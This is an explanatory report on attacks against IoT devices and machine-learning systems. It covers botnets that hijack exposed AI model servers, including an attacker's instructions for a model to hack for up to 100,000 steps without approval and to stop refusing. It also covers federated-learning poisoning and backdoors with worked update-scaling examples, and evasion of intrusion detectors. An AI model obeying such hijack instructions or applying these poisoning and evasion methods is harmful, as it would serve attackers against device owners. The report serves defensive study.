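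NadMesh, which appeared in early July, searches for Ollama and similar tools but mostly collects credentials for cloud services. The Hacker News reports that the operator's control panel listed 3,811 unique keys for Amazon's cloud. Of the panel's 100 latest records, 47 contained stolen credentials and 41 listed the models available on a machine. Some of those models had a label suggesting that they ran in the cloud and that the hijacked machine only had access to them. Someone who takes over a modest computer may therefore be able to use a much larger model at the owner's expense.

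The panel is an unreliable measure of NadMesh's size. One counter showed 17,700 total installations, while another showed 95,700 in the past day. One display listed 16 active bots and the next listed 12. XLab's sensors recorded about 139 addresses a day spreading the malware in early July. The operator wants access to models but still gets in mainly through older kinds of security mistakes. Just over half of the break-in attempts XLab recorded targeted Docker and Jenkins, two common developer tools.

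The third campaign used other people's models to plan attacks. The security company Symantec set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service, and an attacker's software sent it a complete set of working instructions. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* reports that the instructions were for the model to scan for targets, break into websites, steal databases and install cryptocurrency miners, for up to 100,000 steps without human approval. The request defined about 74 tools, including some for controlling a botnet. The owner of a real model would have paid for the computing, and the attacker would have avoided a ban by a commercial provider.

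A day later, a request from a different address asked the decoy to decode a script for installing a miner. The script was written to find folders belonging to go2rtc, a program that streams video in smart-camera gateways and home automation systems, and hide the miner there. This campaign is the closest of the three to household devices, but Symantec captured the script without running it, and the account lists no camera server that it infected. The same people may not have sent both requests, since the addresses differed.

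Home computers can be exposed in the same way as these servers. Someone might install Ollama on a desktop to keep conversations private, then make it reachable from outside the home to use it on a phone. If it has no password, strangers can use it too, and a flaw that lets them run commands would put them on the same local network as the household's cameras. Attackers would gain much less from a doorbell that runs only its own small detection model.

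### A botnet written partly by a language model

Operators can also use language models to write the malware. Unit 42 found clear traces of this in TuxBot, an unfinished botnet kit for IoT devices. The code contains comments in which a language model worked through programming problems, broke off and referred to "the user", meaning the developer. The Hacker News reports that the developer also left in a safety disclaimer that the model had attached to the code.

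TuxBot is designed to try 1,496 combinations of usernames and passwords and to attack more than 30 families of IoT devices. It has several backup methods for receiving commands, and part of its code comes from Mirai and Aisuru. But in the samples that Unit 42 examined, several functions failed, including the system for exploiting known flaws, and the cryptocurrency miner was only a placeholder.

Unit 42 says that a manual review of the code would have fixed the errors, and that better versions may already exist. One of the samples dates from January 2026 or earlier, so its defects are weak evidence of what a developer could produce with a newer model. The kit's breadth has more lasting significance than its defects, because one person seems to have assembled it.

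### What the operators are paid for

A TV box hijacked by GreedyRat typically runs six to eight programs that sell its bandwidth to legitimate platforms, which pay about $0.20 per gigabyte. GreedyRat's accounts show that a pool of 100,000 devices on one platform earned about $4,500 in July 2026, or 4.5 cents per device. XLab estimates that the whole operation earns about 500,000 yuan a month, including income from advertising fraud and from renting out hijacked boxes as remote-controlled phones. More than 100,000 boxes are active each day, so the average is at most 5 yuan, or roughly 70 US cents, per active box each month.

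At those prices, an operator can't afford to study each product. Bandwidth works the same on a camera as on a TV box, and buyers for it are easy to find. KimWolf's sellers offered unlimited use of their proxies for $1,400 a month. Altering a detector requires knowledge of that model and a customer who cares about a particular camera. The owner could also notice a fault and unplug the device, which would end the operator's income from it.

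In October 2025, Aisuru's operators shifted from flooding targets with traffic towards renting out hundreds of thousands of devices as proxies, which Krebs on Security calls a quieter and more sustainable business. The operators of PoeLLM and NadMesh sought computing power and credentials, which are also easy to sell or use. No account of these botnets describes an operator changing what a model told its owner. Symantec did capture instructions meant to stop a model from refusing requests, but only so that it would work for the attacker.

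This pattern could change for a buyer with a specific target, such as a burglar or an intelligence service. Tampering with a device's model would also be harder to detect. Researchers usually find botnets by watching for the traffic they produce, such as scans, floods and contact with control servers, or by setting up decoys. A camera that had stopped reporting one person's face would produce no extra traffic, and its owner might not suspect anything until after a break-in.

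## Could hijacked devices corrupt a model they help to train?

An attacker who wants a doorbell to ignore a particular face normally has to hijack that doorbell, or at least gain access to its video or updates. If the manufacturer trains the detector by federated learning, hijacking other people's doorbells might be enough, because every participating doorbell helps train the model they all receive.

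### One round of training

At the start of a round, the server picks n devices and sends them the current weights, w. After training briefly, each device subtracts w from its new weights and sends the difference, its update, to the server. With u₁ to uₙ for the updates, the server then computes:

new w = w + (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ) / n

This method is called federated averaging. Many systems give more weight to devices with more data or multiply the average by a step size, but the server still never receives the data, so it can't check whether an update came from honest training.

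Suppose 100 devices take part and one of the model's weights is 0.50. The 99 honest devices each send an update of 0.01 for that weight. The operator of the last device wants to change the weight by −0.80, to −0.30, so the device multiplies this change by 100 and sends −80. The average update is (99 × 0.01 − 80)/100 = −0.79, which makes the new weight −0.29. The operator can do the same with every weight, so a single device can replace the whole model.

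*Federated Learning for Malware Detection in IoT Devices* (2021) describes a related attack that reverses training. The hijacked devices multiply their updates by a negative number, chosen so that the average factor across all devices is −1 instead of 1. If only one device in 100 were hijacked, it would have to multiply its update by −199.

Clipping limits this damage. The server measures the length of each update (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) and scales any update longer than a limit, C, down to length C. The updates from m bad devices can then add at most mC to the total, so they shift the mean of n updates by at most mC/n. For one device in 100, that is 1% of C, however large an update it sends. The mean can differ by up to twice as much from what it would have been if the same devices had sent honest updates. Small shifts in the same direction can also add up over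 many rounds, although honest updates counteract them.

### Lower accuracy or a hidden trigger

Some poisoning makes a model worse for everyone, while a backdoor changes the output only on inputs that contain its trigger. *Exploiting Layer-Specific Vulnerabilities to Backdoor Attack in Federated Learning* (2026) looks for the layers of a model that matter most to a backdoor. Its attack had a high success rate and preserved the model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed it.

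A general loss of accuracy can go unnoticed too. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) point out in *Back to the Drawing Board* that a company whose model reaches about 80% accuracy may never learn that it could have reached 85%.

An attacker who controls the training software can write any update. One who can change only the data has to let the device train normally on false examples, and this attack is usually weaker. In *Federated Art Chase* (2026), malicious devices relabelled pictures of circles as donuts. This had little effect even when half the devices were malicious, unless they relabelled most of the system's circle pictures. That is reassuring for common objects, but a handful of devices might hold most of the examples of something that few doorbells record.

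### Poisoning an intrusion detector

*FedMADE* (2024) tested an intrusion detector that IoT devices trained together, with between 5% and 40% of the devices training on falsely labelled traffic. In one case, with 35% of devices doing so and plain averaging of all the devices' contributions, the detector still recognised 94.44% of attack traffic but only 23.22% of harmless traffic, so more than three-quarters of the harmless traffic would have set off an alarm. An intruder would prefer a detector that misses attacks, but an owner might well switch off one that raises so many false alarms.

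The damage depends on more than the share of bad devices. In *BRFID* (2026), one of three participants flipped up to 60% of its labels. The shared detector's accuracy stayed stable, but that of the attacker's own model fell from 99.96% to 84.33%. The test used general network traffic and a different way of combining models, so it doesn't contradict the earlier result.

An attacker may be able to corrupt the model without hijacking a device that trains it. *DÏoT* (2018) describes home gateways that jointly learn what normal IoT traffic looks like. A hijacked smart plug behind one of them can send forged packets, and the gateway may learn to accept them as normal. Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues studied this kind of system in *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning-based IoT Intrusion Detection System* (2020). The survey *Federated Learning for Intrusion Detection System* (2021) reports that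 their attack slowly built a backdoor by adding small amounts of malicious traffic to the training data. Clipping offers little protection because the gateway follows the training procedure correctly and its update can be of normal size.

### How large a share could an attacker hold?

In many poisoning experiments, the attacker controls 20% or more of the devices. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider this unrealistic for large systems. Google's Gboard keyboard, which uses federated learning, has about a billion installations, so an attacker with 25% of them would control 250 million phones. The researchers propose limiting the share of compromised devices to at most 0.1% for attackers who can only change data and at most 0.01% for those who can write updates directly.

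Part of their argument is that an attacker with enough access to corrupt the model could earn more from stolen logins or advertising fraud. The attacker would have to buy or hijack the devices, avoid detection and keep the malicious code working as the training software changed. Botnet operators have roughly followed the more profitable course.

The server also samples only a few devices in each round, so most rounds include no hijacked ones. With clipping, attacks by 1% of devices lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point in most of the tests.

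Their evidence that even plain averaging is safe is weaker. For one set of handwritten characters, they report in the introduction that direct attacks by 0.01% of devices cut accuracy from 83.4% to 73.4%, but in the results section they put the loss at about 2 points. They also score each model by its best accuracy in any round, so a model that an attacker ruined later would still score well. If 0.01% of devices are bad and a server picks 50 a round, about five rounds in 1,000 will include a bad device. Without clipping, each of those rounds is a chance to replace the model. Cao and Gong (2022) similarly object in *MPAF* that one bad device chosen near the end of training can do serious damage.

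The attacker's share is the number of hijacked participants divided by the total number of participants. The slides for *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning-based Intrusion Detection System* put Mirai at more than 145,000 devices, and KimWolf had about two million. The table also includes 20,000 devices, or 1% of KimWolf.

| Hijacked participants | Share of 1 million | Share of 10 million | Share of 1 billion |
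|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 2% | 0.2% | 0.002% |
| 145,000 | 14.5% | 1.45% | 0.0145% |
| 2 million | Not possible | 20% | 0.2% |

A random sample contains, on average, the same share of bad devices as the whole population, so with clipping, the percentages are also the average limit on the shift in each round, as a fraction of C.

For a system the size of Gboard, the table supports Shejwalkar and colleagues. A single type of doorbell may have far fewer users, and 0.01% of a million doorbells is only 100 devices. But the table's figures include only hijacked devices that take part in the training. KimWolf's TV boxes would be useless against a model trained by doorbells, and a botnet of mixed devices may include very few doorbells of the right type.

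### Fake participants and independent malware

Cao and Gong's attack avoids the effort of hijacking devices by adding fake participants, many of which can run as simulated phones on one computer. The attacker chooses a useless model, such as one with random weights. In every round, each fake participant sends a greatly enlarged update that points from the current model towards the useless one. The fake participants need no training data, and their updates add up over the rounds because they always point towards the same model.

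In tests with 1,000 genuine participants, adding 10 fake ones was enough to reduce plain averaging to random guessing. On a set of shopping records, 100 fake participants cut accuracy by 32% even though the server discarded extreme values. Clipping, which limits the size of each update, helped only partly. On small pictures of clothing, the best accuracy under attack was 0.68, compared with 0.85 without an attack. A tighter limit also hindered learning from genuine participants.

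These results are consistent with the finding that clipping works when attackers control 1% of devices, because the share of fakes here was about ten times as high. The two sides disagree mainly about whether an attacker could reach that share. *Fake or Compromised?* (2024) calls fake participants a realistic threat, while Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that a competent provider already keeps them out. A doorbell manufacturer can make faking devices harder by installing a different secret key in each one at the factory, so that extracting one key lets an attacker imitate only one doorbell. An app that anyone can install on a simulated phone is harder to protect.

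Researchers have continued to look for attacks that need fewer resources. *Sybil-based Virtual Data Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) describes an attack in which one malicious participant creates fake participants to strengthen its effect. In *XFED*, Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026) remove the need for hijacked devices to communicate, so there is no control server for the police to seize. Malware on each device computes an honest update and adds a change in the opposite direction. It bases the size of that change on how far the shared model has moved in earlier rounds, so the update doesn't stand out.

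The attack solves the problem of coordinating infected devices, but the attacker still has to infect enough of them. Most of the paper's tests assume that 20% of participants are malicious, which in a system of a million devices means 200,000 infections. Botnets have been larger than that, but their devices were not all participants in one federated model. The paper's scenario of malware on phones that train Gboard is hypothetical.

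Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, tested backdoors under more realistic conditions. Of 100 participating devices, 1–10% were malicious, and the server picked 10 devices at random each round. The devices had different data, computing power and connections, and the attackers did not enlarge their updates. Several backdoors still worked well on images and text, but results on tabular data were much less consistent. At one particular share of malicious devices, one attack succeeded but also ruined the model's ordinary accuracy, which would have exposed it. Adding more malicious devices didn't always make the attacks more effective.

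These results support the claim that earlier studies exaggerated the risk, but one of the paper's calculations understates it. Chen and colleagues put the chance of an attack lasting five consecutive rounds at 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. That is the chance that one particular device takes part in all five. If 10 of the 100 devices are hijacked, at least one of them takes part in about 67% of rounds, and the chance that at least one takes part in each of five consecutive rounds is about 13%.

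They also compared 14 federated-learning platforms and simulators, and 11 listed no protection against poisoning. Most did offer differential privacy, which adds noise to hide individual contributions and usually involves clipping. A developer who leaves it off may have only plain averaging. Shejwalkar and colleagues' conclusion that simple defences suffice therefore doesn't apply to a manufacturer that hasn't switched one on. Their study also excludes backdoors, which would be more useful to a burglar than a detector that is less accurate overall.

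### What robust aggregation discards

A server can reduce the effect of extreme updates by replacing the average with a rule such as the median or trimmed mean. Suppose five devices send 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03 and −80 for one weight. The mean is about −16, but the median, the middle value, is 0.02. A trimmed mean drops the largest and smallest values and averages the rest, which gives about 0.017.

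Now suppose that all five devices are honest but only one has recorded snow. Four send 0 for a weight that helps to recognise people in snow, and the fifth sends 0.5. The median and trimmed mean are both 0, so the model learns nothing about snow from this round. The server has no simple way to tell unusual data from an attack because, according to Sen and Dasgupta, it cannot see the data on each device.

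Other rules compare whole updates. Krum keeps the one update that is closest to its neighbours, and Multi-Krum repeats the selection and averages several. FoolsGold instead reduces the influence of devices whose updates are too much alike, since fake participants often send similar ones. This can penalise honest devices with similar surroundings, while Krum can reject the update of an honest device in an unusual place.

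The table combines two sets of tests. The middle column gives Shejwalkar and colleagues' results for small photographs spread unevenly among 1,000 devices. The last column shows how many percentage points of accuracy a model for handwritten digits lost under Mouri and colleagues' attack when 20% of participants were malicious.

| Rule | Accuracy without an attack | Points lost under attack |
|---|---|---|
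| Plain averaging | 86.6% | 81.4 |
| Clipping, then averaging | 86.6% | Not tested |
| Trimmed mean | 86.6% | 15.2 |
| Multi-Krum | 86.2% | 12.5 |
| Median | 84.2% | 12.2 |
| Krum | 46.9% | Not tested |

Krum's accuracy is poor because it relies on one device's data in each round. The other rules have much better average accuracy, but accuracy could still fall a lot for the few devices with unusual data. Comparing updates in pairs also takes a lot of computing. With 5,000 devices in a round, there are about 12.5 million pairs, and each comparison covers every weight in the model.

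FLTrust was the most consistent defence in Mouri and colleagues' tests, losing 7.4 points on the digits. The server trains on a small trusted dataset and gives less influence to updates that point in a different direction from its own. The researchers object that a server in federated learning should not hold participants' data. That objection matters for private messages, but a doorbell manufacturer could use pictures it already owns. The trusted set would still need to include pictures of snow, or FLTrust could also reject updates from doorbells that had recorded it.

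Privacy protections can prevent the server from making any of these comparisons. In secure aggregation, devices mask their updates so that the server can compute the total but not the median. Each device could clip its own update before masking it, but a hijacked device could skip that step unless the system required proof of clipping. *SecureDyn-FL* (2026) combines encrypted updates with a trusted auditor, which compares each device's update with other updates and with that device's history. The auditor can then accept the update, reduce its influence or reject it. Device owners have to trust the auditor, although they no longer have to reveal their updates to the server.

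## Can malicious traffic get past the models that look for it?

An intrusion detector on the home gateway may flag a hijacked doorbell even if the doorbell seems to work normally. To avoid an alarm, the attacker has to make the doorbell's traffic look harmless while still using the doorbell to flood a target, guess passwords or contact a control server.

### From packets to a score

A network intrusion detector works on packets, whereas a jamming detector reads radio measurements. The intrusion detector groups packets into flows. A flow is a series of packets with the same two addresses, protocol and two port numbers, which identify the programs at each end. The detector turns each flow into a short list of numbers, called features. Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Kabachi (2026), in *Out of Sync, Out of Sight*, cut each flow into two-second windows and compute five features for each: the number of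 packets, the total bytes, the time the packets span, and the mean and standard deviation of the gaps between them.

Suppose a doorbell uploads video at 200 packets of 1,200 bytes each second. A two-second window contains 400 packets and 480,000 bytes, with an average of 5 milliseconds between packets. If malware on the doorbell tries a password on a stranger's router, the window might contain six packets and 400 bytes. Many detectors also use the destination, ports and protocol. None of these features depends on the packets' contents, so the detector can work on encrypted traffic.

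A model then scores the features. It may be a classifier, trained on flows labelled harmless or malicious, or an anomaly detector, trained only on normal traffic. Many classifiers are ensembles of decision trees, such as random forests, in which the trees vote. A common anomaly detector is the autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. It reconstructs familiar traffic well, so a large error suggests something unusual, and the detector raises an alarm when the error passes a threshold.

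### Why the published accuracies are so high

Researchers mostly train and test these models on a few public datasets.

| Dataset | Contents |
|---|---|
| N-BaIoT | Numerical features of traffic from nine kinds of IoT device, both normal and infected with the botnets Mirai and BASHLITE |
| IoT-23 | Normal and malicious IoT traffic, including port scans, DDoS and malware contacting its control server |
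| TON_IoT | Network traffic, device readings and operating-system data from a university testbed, with attacks that include ransomware and DDoS |
| Bot-IoT | More than 72 million records of normal and botnet traffic from the same university |

Models that look for malicious traffic can get close to perfect scores in tests. In *Robustness Analysis of Machine Learning Models for IoT Intrusion Detection*, Wulnye, Agyemang and colleagues (2026) report that an ensemble of trees classified 99.96% of records in the N-BaIoT dataset correctly. Reddy and Kumar (2026), in *A dataset-centric review of IoT and IIoT intrusion detection*, conclude that such results often fail to carry over to real networks, and they blame the datasets and tests more than the algorithms.

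Some of the datasets are old. N-BaIoT dates from 2018, and its botnets mainly scan for devices and flood targets with traffic. Many hijacked TV boxes now behave quite differently, relaying web traffic for paying customers. The data also often comes from artificial settings. *Intrusion Detection Datasets for IIoT and ICS* reviews 23 industrial datasets, only two of which came from real operating environments.

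A model can also score well in tests by learning quirks of the testbed. *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection* (Roy and Minu, 2026) examined a recent dataset of 3.6 million flows. Excluding man-in-the-middle attacks, 99.5% of the malicious flows came from one machine. The testers had also recorded each type of attack at a different time, so a model could learn the dates instead of the behaviour. Adding timestamps raised one tree ensemble's macro-F1 score from 92.6% to 99.3%. Macro-F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alerts that are real, then averages the result with the same measure for harmless traffic.

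Leakage between training and test data can also inflate a model's results. If researchers shuffle all the flows before dividing them, flows from the same recording end up in both sets. In one comparison, a model caught 93.7% of attacks after such a split but only 79.7% when the test recordings were new. The effect on the overall score was less clear. With behavioural features alone, the random split raised the detection rate but also caused more false alarms, and macro-F1 fell by 3.9 points.

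Averages also hid complete failures. Using only behavioural features, all four models in the study missed every flow in which malware disguised its signals as ordinary address lookups. These made up only 0.15% of the flows in their recordings, and each looked like a normal lookup on its own. Roy and Minu recommend testing on separate recordings, removing addresses and timestamps, repeating the test with several models and random splits, and reporting the detection rate for each attack.

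### Eleven alerts for each real one

Even a correct accuracy figure can mislead when attacks are rare. Suppose a gateway handles 1,000,000 flows, of which 1,000 are malicious. Its detector catches 99% of the malicious flows and raises a false alarm on 1% of the harmless ones.

| | Flows | Alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 1,000 | 990 |
| Harmless | 999,000 | 9,990 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,980 |

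Only 990 of the 10,980 alerts are real, or 9%. An owner would have to check about 11 alerts to find one malicious flow. The detector is 99% accurate, but a program that labelled everything harmless would be 99.9% accurate. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1% for half the alerts to be real.

Many datasets hide this problem because they contain a far higher share of attacks than a real network would. *Classification and Analysis of Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks in IoT*, by Abrishami, Dadkhah and colleagues, used a sample of 20,000 Bot-IoT records, of which 19,523 were attacks. On that sample, the detector in the example, with the same 1% false-alarm rate, would raise about 19,328 real alerts and five false ones, so false alarms would seem very rare.

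False alarms also limit how a gateway can respond, because automatically blocking every suspicious flow would regularly interrupt devices that are working normally. In this example, any defence that raises the false-alarm rate from 1% to 2% adds another 9,990 alerts.

### Features on paper and packets on the wire

A feature-space attack tests evasion by editing the features directly, while a problem-space attack changes the traffic itself. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019) formalised the distinction, and *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2021) illustrates it with the duration of a flow. A researcher can increase the duration by entering a larger number, but an attacker has to rewrite the malware to communicate more slowly without breaking the attack.

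Debicha, Kenaza and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Adversarial Traffic Generation*, sort common features by how much control an outside attacker has over them.

| Features | The attacker's control |
|---|---|
| Duration, packets sent, bytes sent | Direct, through delays, extra packets or padding |
| Total packets, total bytes, packets per second | Indirect, because these follow from other features |
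| Packets and bytes sent back, protocol, port numbers | None |

Traffic features depend on one another, which rules out many changes that would be possible in an image. If malware sends 10 packets in 10 seconds, its rate is one packet per second. Spreading those 10 packets over 20 seconds halves the rate, so a record that changes the duration to 20 seconds but keeps the old rate describes traffic that cannot exist.

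The attack's purpose also limits how its traffic can be changed. A flood has to send enough traffic to overwhelm its target, and a port scan has to try many ports. The last row of the table is a little too strict, because a program can often choose its own port number, and a botnet operator who runs the control server can also shape the replies.

A defender can use these limits by choosing features that are hard to fake. *A Novel Perturb-ability Score to Mitigate Evasion Adversarial Attacks on Flow-Based ML-NIDS* (2024) proposes scoring each feature by how far an attacker could alter it in real traffic. But leaving out easily altered features may also remove useful ones, such as duration, which helps to identify attackers who make no effort to hide.

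### What happens when only the numbers change

*Adversarial Attacks in IoT* (2025) tested an idealized attacker who had full knowledge of the models and could change the features of IoT-23 flows directly. Projected gradient descent reduced the accuracy of a neural network from 69% to 32%, a decision tree from 77% to 52%, and a support vector machine, which separates classes with a boundary, from 74% to 55%. The study calls the decision tree the most robust, although the support vector machine lost less accuracy and remained more accurate under attack.

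The researchers scaled each feature to run from 0 to 1 and let it change by up to 0.03. If the longest flow in the data lasted ten hours, a flow's duration could change by 18 minutes. The features also included the protocol and the addresses, which cannot change by 3%. The test therefore shows that the models are fragile, but not that anyone could send the altered traffic. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (Nassiri et al., 2026) likewise treats its own feature changes only as evidence of a weakness in the model.

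The usual response is adversarial training, which means training the model on altered attacks, as Mądry and colleagues did with altered images. Debicha and colleagues warn that it often lowers accuracy on harmless traffic and takes a lot of computing. In *A Review of Resilient IoT Systems*, Alotaibi (2025) adds that researchers have mostly shown its benefits on particular datasets or attacks, not in large-scale deployments. If the training examples include impossible flows, the model may lose some accuracy on ordinary traffic in exchange for protection it doesn't need.

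### A disguise that disappeared in the packets

Bunzel and Siwakoti (2026) encountered the difference between features and packets in *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*. They used an existing attack, PANDA, which arranges 235 packets as an image and applies the fast gradient sign method to the part that records the gaps between packets. The attacker knew the type of model and its input features, and could collect normal IoT traffic to train a substitute model.

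The altered pictures clearly changed the autoencoder's error, but most of the effect disappeared when the researchers saved them as packet recordings and read them back. The attacks then looked nearly as suspicious as they had before the alteration. The conversion undid much of the adjustment because a recording stores times in whole microseconds and each packet has to come after the previous one.

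They also built two extra detectors for this kind of attack. One measures how much of the autoencoder's error falls on the gaps. It missed 111 of 39,058 altered windows and wrongly flagged two of 39,058 unaltered ones. On a smart bulb, however, it caught just 28% of altered port scans and 24% of altered service scans. This test used the pictures, before any conversion to packets. The other detector worked on the converted packets and missed 19 of 1,342 windows, with one false alarm. But those packets had already lost most of their disguise, so the original detector would probably have caught many of them.

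The detectors' false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic is uncertain. The tests had exactly one unaltered window for each altered one, so many of the unaltered windows may have been the original attacks, which are a poor guide to false alarms in a normal household. Both detectors also use only timing, and the tests assumed that the attacker didn't know about them. An attacker who did could change packet sizes instead.

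### An outsider with a substitute model

Debicha and colleagues gave their attacker no access to the detector. The attacker trained a substitute detector on similar traffic, then moved each malicious flow's duration, packet count and byte count towards the average for harmless flows until the substitute classified it as harmless. After each step, the method brought the values back within limits meant to keep the traffic realistic.

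The altered flows often got past the real detector too. One tree ensemble's detection rate for DDoS fell from 100% to 14% on Bot-IoT and from 96% to 38% on TON_IoT. Detection of backdoor traffic, which lets an attacker control a machine remotely, fell from over 90% to under 10% for all four types of model. The changes to the flows were small, with durations differing by at most about a second on average.

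The researchers gave half of each dataset to the attacker and half to the defender, so both learned from the same testbed. A real outsider would be at a disadvantage, because they would have to imitate an unfamiliar network. The results also measure only detection, so they don't establish that the altered floods and backdoors would still have worked. An earlier paper, *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), makes the same criticism of studies that alter real traffic.

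As a defence, the team put an ensemble of 13 small models in front of the detector. Each model was trained to spot signs of tampering in one feature, and the more reliable models were given more weight. With the better of two ways of combining the votes, average detection of altered attacks rose from 49–64% to 63–74% across the four types of detector. With the other, detection fell from 50% to 39% for one combination of models, which is strange because the filter should only add detections.

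The filter leaves the original detector unchanged, so the detector performs as well as before on ordinary traffic. The whole system may perform worse on that traffic, because the filter can raise false alarms of its own.

### Moving packets into another window

Ennaji and colleagues kept the traffic valid by changing only when packets were sent. Their attacker knew nothing about the model and never queried it, but had to guess the length and starting point of the detector's time windows. Small shifts in timing moved some packets into a neighbouring window, which changed the features of both windows but left the packets' contents and order the same.

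The table gives the share of previously detected attack windows that escaped detection when packets could be shifted in time by up to one second. DataSense is a 2025 dataset from a testbed of 40 devices.

| Attack traffic | Random forest | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| DataSense, DDoS | 86.7% | 96.3% |
| DataSense, DoS | 79.4% | 91.4% |
| TON_IoT, backdoor | 22.5% | 23.5% |
| TON_IoT, ransomware | 6.1% | 40.7% |
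| TON_IoT, DDoS | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The two DDoS rows differ so much because the DataSense attacks were slow. They tie up a server by holding connections open with occasional packets, so moving a few packets greatly changes a window. The random forest, an ensemble, resisted much better than the neural network on ransomware but did badly on the slow attacks. Its overall accuracy on DataSense DoS was still 91%, even though it now missed most of the attack windows it had previously detected.

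These percentages probably overstate the danger. They count a window as escaped if the attacker emptied it, even though its packets had only moved to an adjacent window. As with the factory jamming detector, catching one window may also be enough to raise the alarm. The researchers shifted packet times in recordings without running the attacks again, though a one-second delay should matter little to an attack that is slow by design.

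Varying when the windows start and how long they last might make their boundaries harder to guess. It would also make the features of ordinary traffic less consistent, which could cause more false alarms.

### Teaching the detector the wrong labels

An attacker who can alter the training data doesn't have to disguise malicious traffic. In label flipping, the attacker changes the labels of training examples but not their features, so the model learns to classify some attacks as harmless. Hijacked devices can flip labels when they help train a detector, but a central collection of labelled traffic is vulnerable too.

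Abrishami and colleagues tested this with support vector machines on their Bot-IoT sample. Their attacker could train a model on the same data, use it to choose records and then change their labels. The ranges cover two versions of the model and two ways of choosing records.

| Labels flipped | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 98–99% |
| 5% | 95–97% |
| 10% | 89–94% |
| 20% | 76–82% |
| 30% | 65–76% |
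| 50% | 46–53% |

The starting accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because a model that called every record an attack would have been right 97.6% of the time. Flipping the labels of only one type of attack mainly made the model miss that type, which would help an intruder who plans to use it.

In *FGSM Attack Transferability from Simulation to Quantum Hardware in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), a small quantum classifier still caught every attack after the researchers flipped 5% or 10% of the attack labels, but missed 38.7% of attacks at 15%. A test with only a few flipped labels can therefore make a model look safer than it is. Wulnye and colleagues found that label flipping cut accuracy by up to 40% on three IoT datasets. Ensembles of trees also lost accuracy, but less than a neural network or a simple linear model.

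One defence compares each record with its nearest neighbours and changes its label if most of them have a different one. Abrishami and colleagues tried it after flipping 30% of labels at random and judged it weak. If they used all 20,000 records, it cut the number of wrong labels from about 6,000 to about 545, but roughly 500 of the remaining errors were attacks labelled harmless. The sample had only 477 truly harmless records, so more than half of the records labelled harmless after the repair were attacks.

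Changing stored labels requires access that few outsiders have. *Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers* (2023) describes how to hide a backdoor in the training traffic without changing any labels, but stresses that poisoning this kind of data is often remarkably hard in practice. Attackers have more opportunity when a detector keeps learning after installation. Such a detector may store old examples and reuse them at every update, and *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026) points out that a single corrupted example can then affect every later version of the model.

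## How do floods and costly inputs stop a model from answering?

A flood of malicious traffic can overwhelm a service even when it is easy to detect. The company that runs a doorbell's server may recognise the flood within seconds and still be unable to answer real requests. An attacker can also overload a model with far fewer requests by choosing inputs that take unusually long to process.

### Packets, requests and reflected replies

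A packet flood fills the target's internet connection or exhausts the equipment behind it. If a server's connection carries 1 gigabit per second and a flood arrives at 2, more than half of all packets never reach the server, including packets from real doorbells. A faster model wouldn't help, because those packets are lost before they reach it. Attackers often use UDP, a protocol that lets a machine send data without first setting up a connection. Cloudflare explains that the receiving machine has to check whether any program is waiting for each packet, so the flood also uses up computing power.

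A request flood consists of complete requests, usually in HTTP, the protocol that browsers and apps use. It needs less bandwidth because the server does most of the computing. Cloudflare's annual threat report (2026) notes that bots can target functions that take a lot of computation, such as complex searches. On a doorbell service, a search through weeks of video would be an obvious target.

A DNS flood targets the servers that translate domain names into numerical addresses. The doorbells may then be unable to look up the address of the model's server, even though that server is working.

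In a reflection attack, the attacker sends small queries to public servers and forges the target's address as the sender, so the servers send their replies to the target. This works over UDP because the servers reply without first confirming who sent the query. Many replies are larger than the queries, which amplifies the attack. If a 60-byte query produces a 3,000-byte reply, 1 gigabit per second of queries becomes 50 gigabits per second of replies. Attackers have used DNS servers and servers running CLDAP, a directory protocol on company networks. According to Cloudflare, CLDAP replies are tens to hundreds of times the size of the queries.

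### One real request in ten

Suppose a cloud service can run 1,000 inferences a second and receives 800 requests a second from real doorbells. An attacker adds 9,000 false requests that the service can't tell from real ones. The share of requests that get an answer is:

1,000 / (800 + 9,000) ≈ 10%

About 82 of the 800 real requests succeed each second, and the model spends more than 90% of its time on false ones. Real requests start to fail long before the flood reaches this size, because the service can handle only 200 requests a second beyond the 800 real ones.

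The calculation applies to a service that drops the requests it can't handle. If the service queues them instead, the queue grows by 8,800 requests a second, and a one-minute flood leaves 528,000 waiting. With 200 spare inferences a second, the service takes another 44 minutes to clear the queue, and the worst-affected alerts arrive almost nine minutes late. Doorbells that resend unanswered requests make the queue even longer.

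### How large the floods are

Companies that sell protection against floods publish most of the figures on them. Cloudflare, which counts attacks on its customers and its own network, blocked 23.2 million network-layer attacks (which exclude HTTP floods) in the first half of 2026. Gibson (2026), in *Massive surge in high-capacity DDoS attacks*, reports that NETSCOUT, another protection company, recorded just over 9.1 million DDoS attacks in the same period. The companies watch different networks, so neither total covers the whole internet, and they may count attacks differently.

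The largest flood in Cloudflare's reports reached 31.4 terabits per second (Tbps). Cloudflare's annual report describes it as a UDP flood from the Aisuru botnet and dates it to November 2025. Techzine's *Aisuru botnet breaks DDoS record with 31.4 Tbps attack* dates it to 19 December, when a campaign against telecoms companies and Cloudflare itself began. November is the better date, because Cloudflare's *2025 Q4 DDoS threat report* also gives it and says that the December campaign came weeks later and peaked at 24 Tbps.

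The record attack lasted 35 seconds. If two million hijacked devices had taken part, each would have needed to send only about 16 megabits per second, which many home connections can support.

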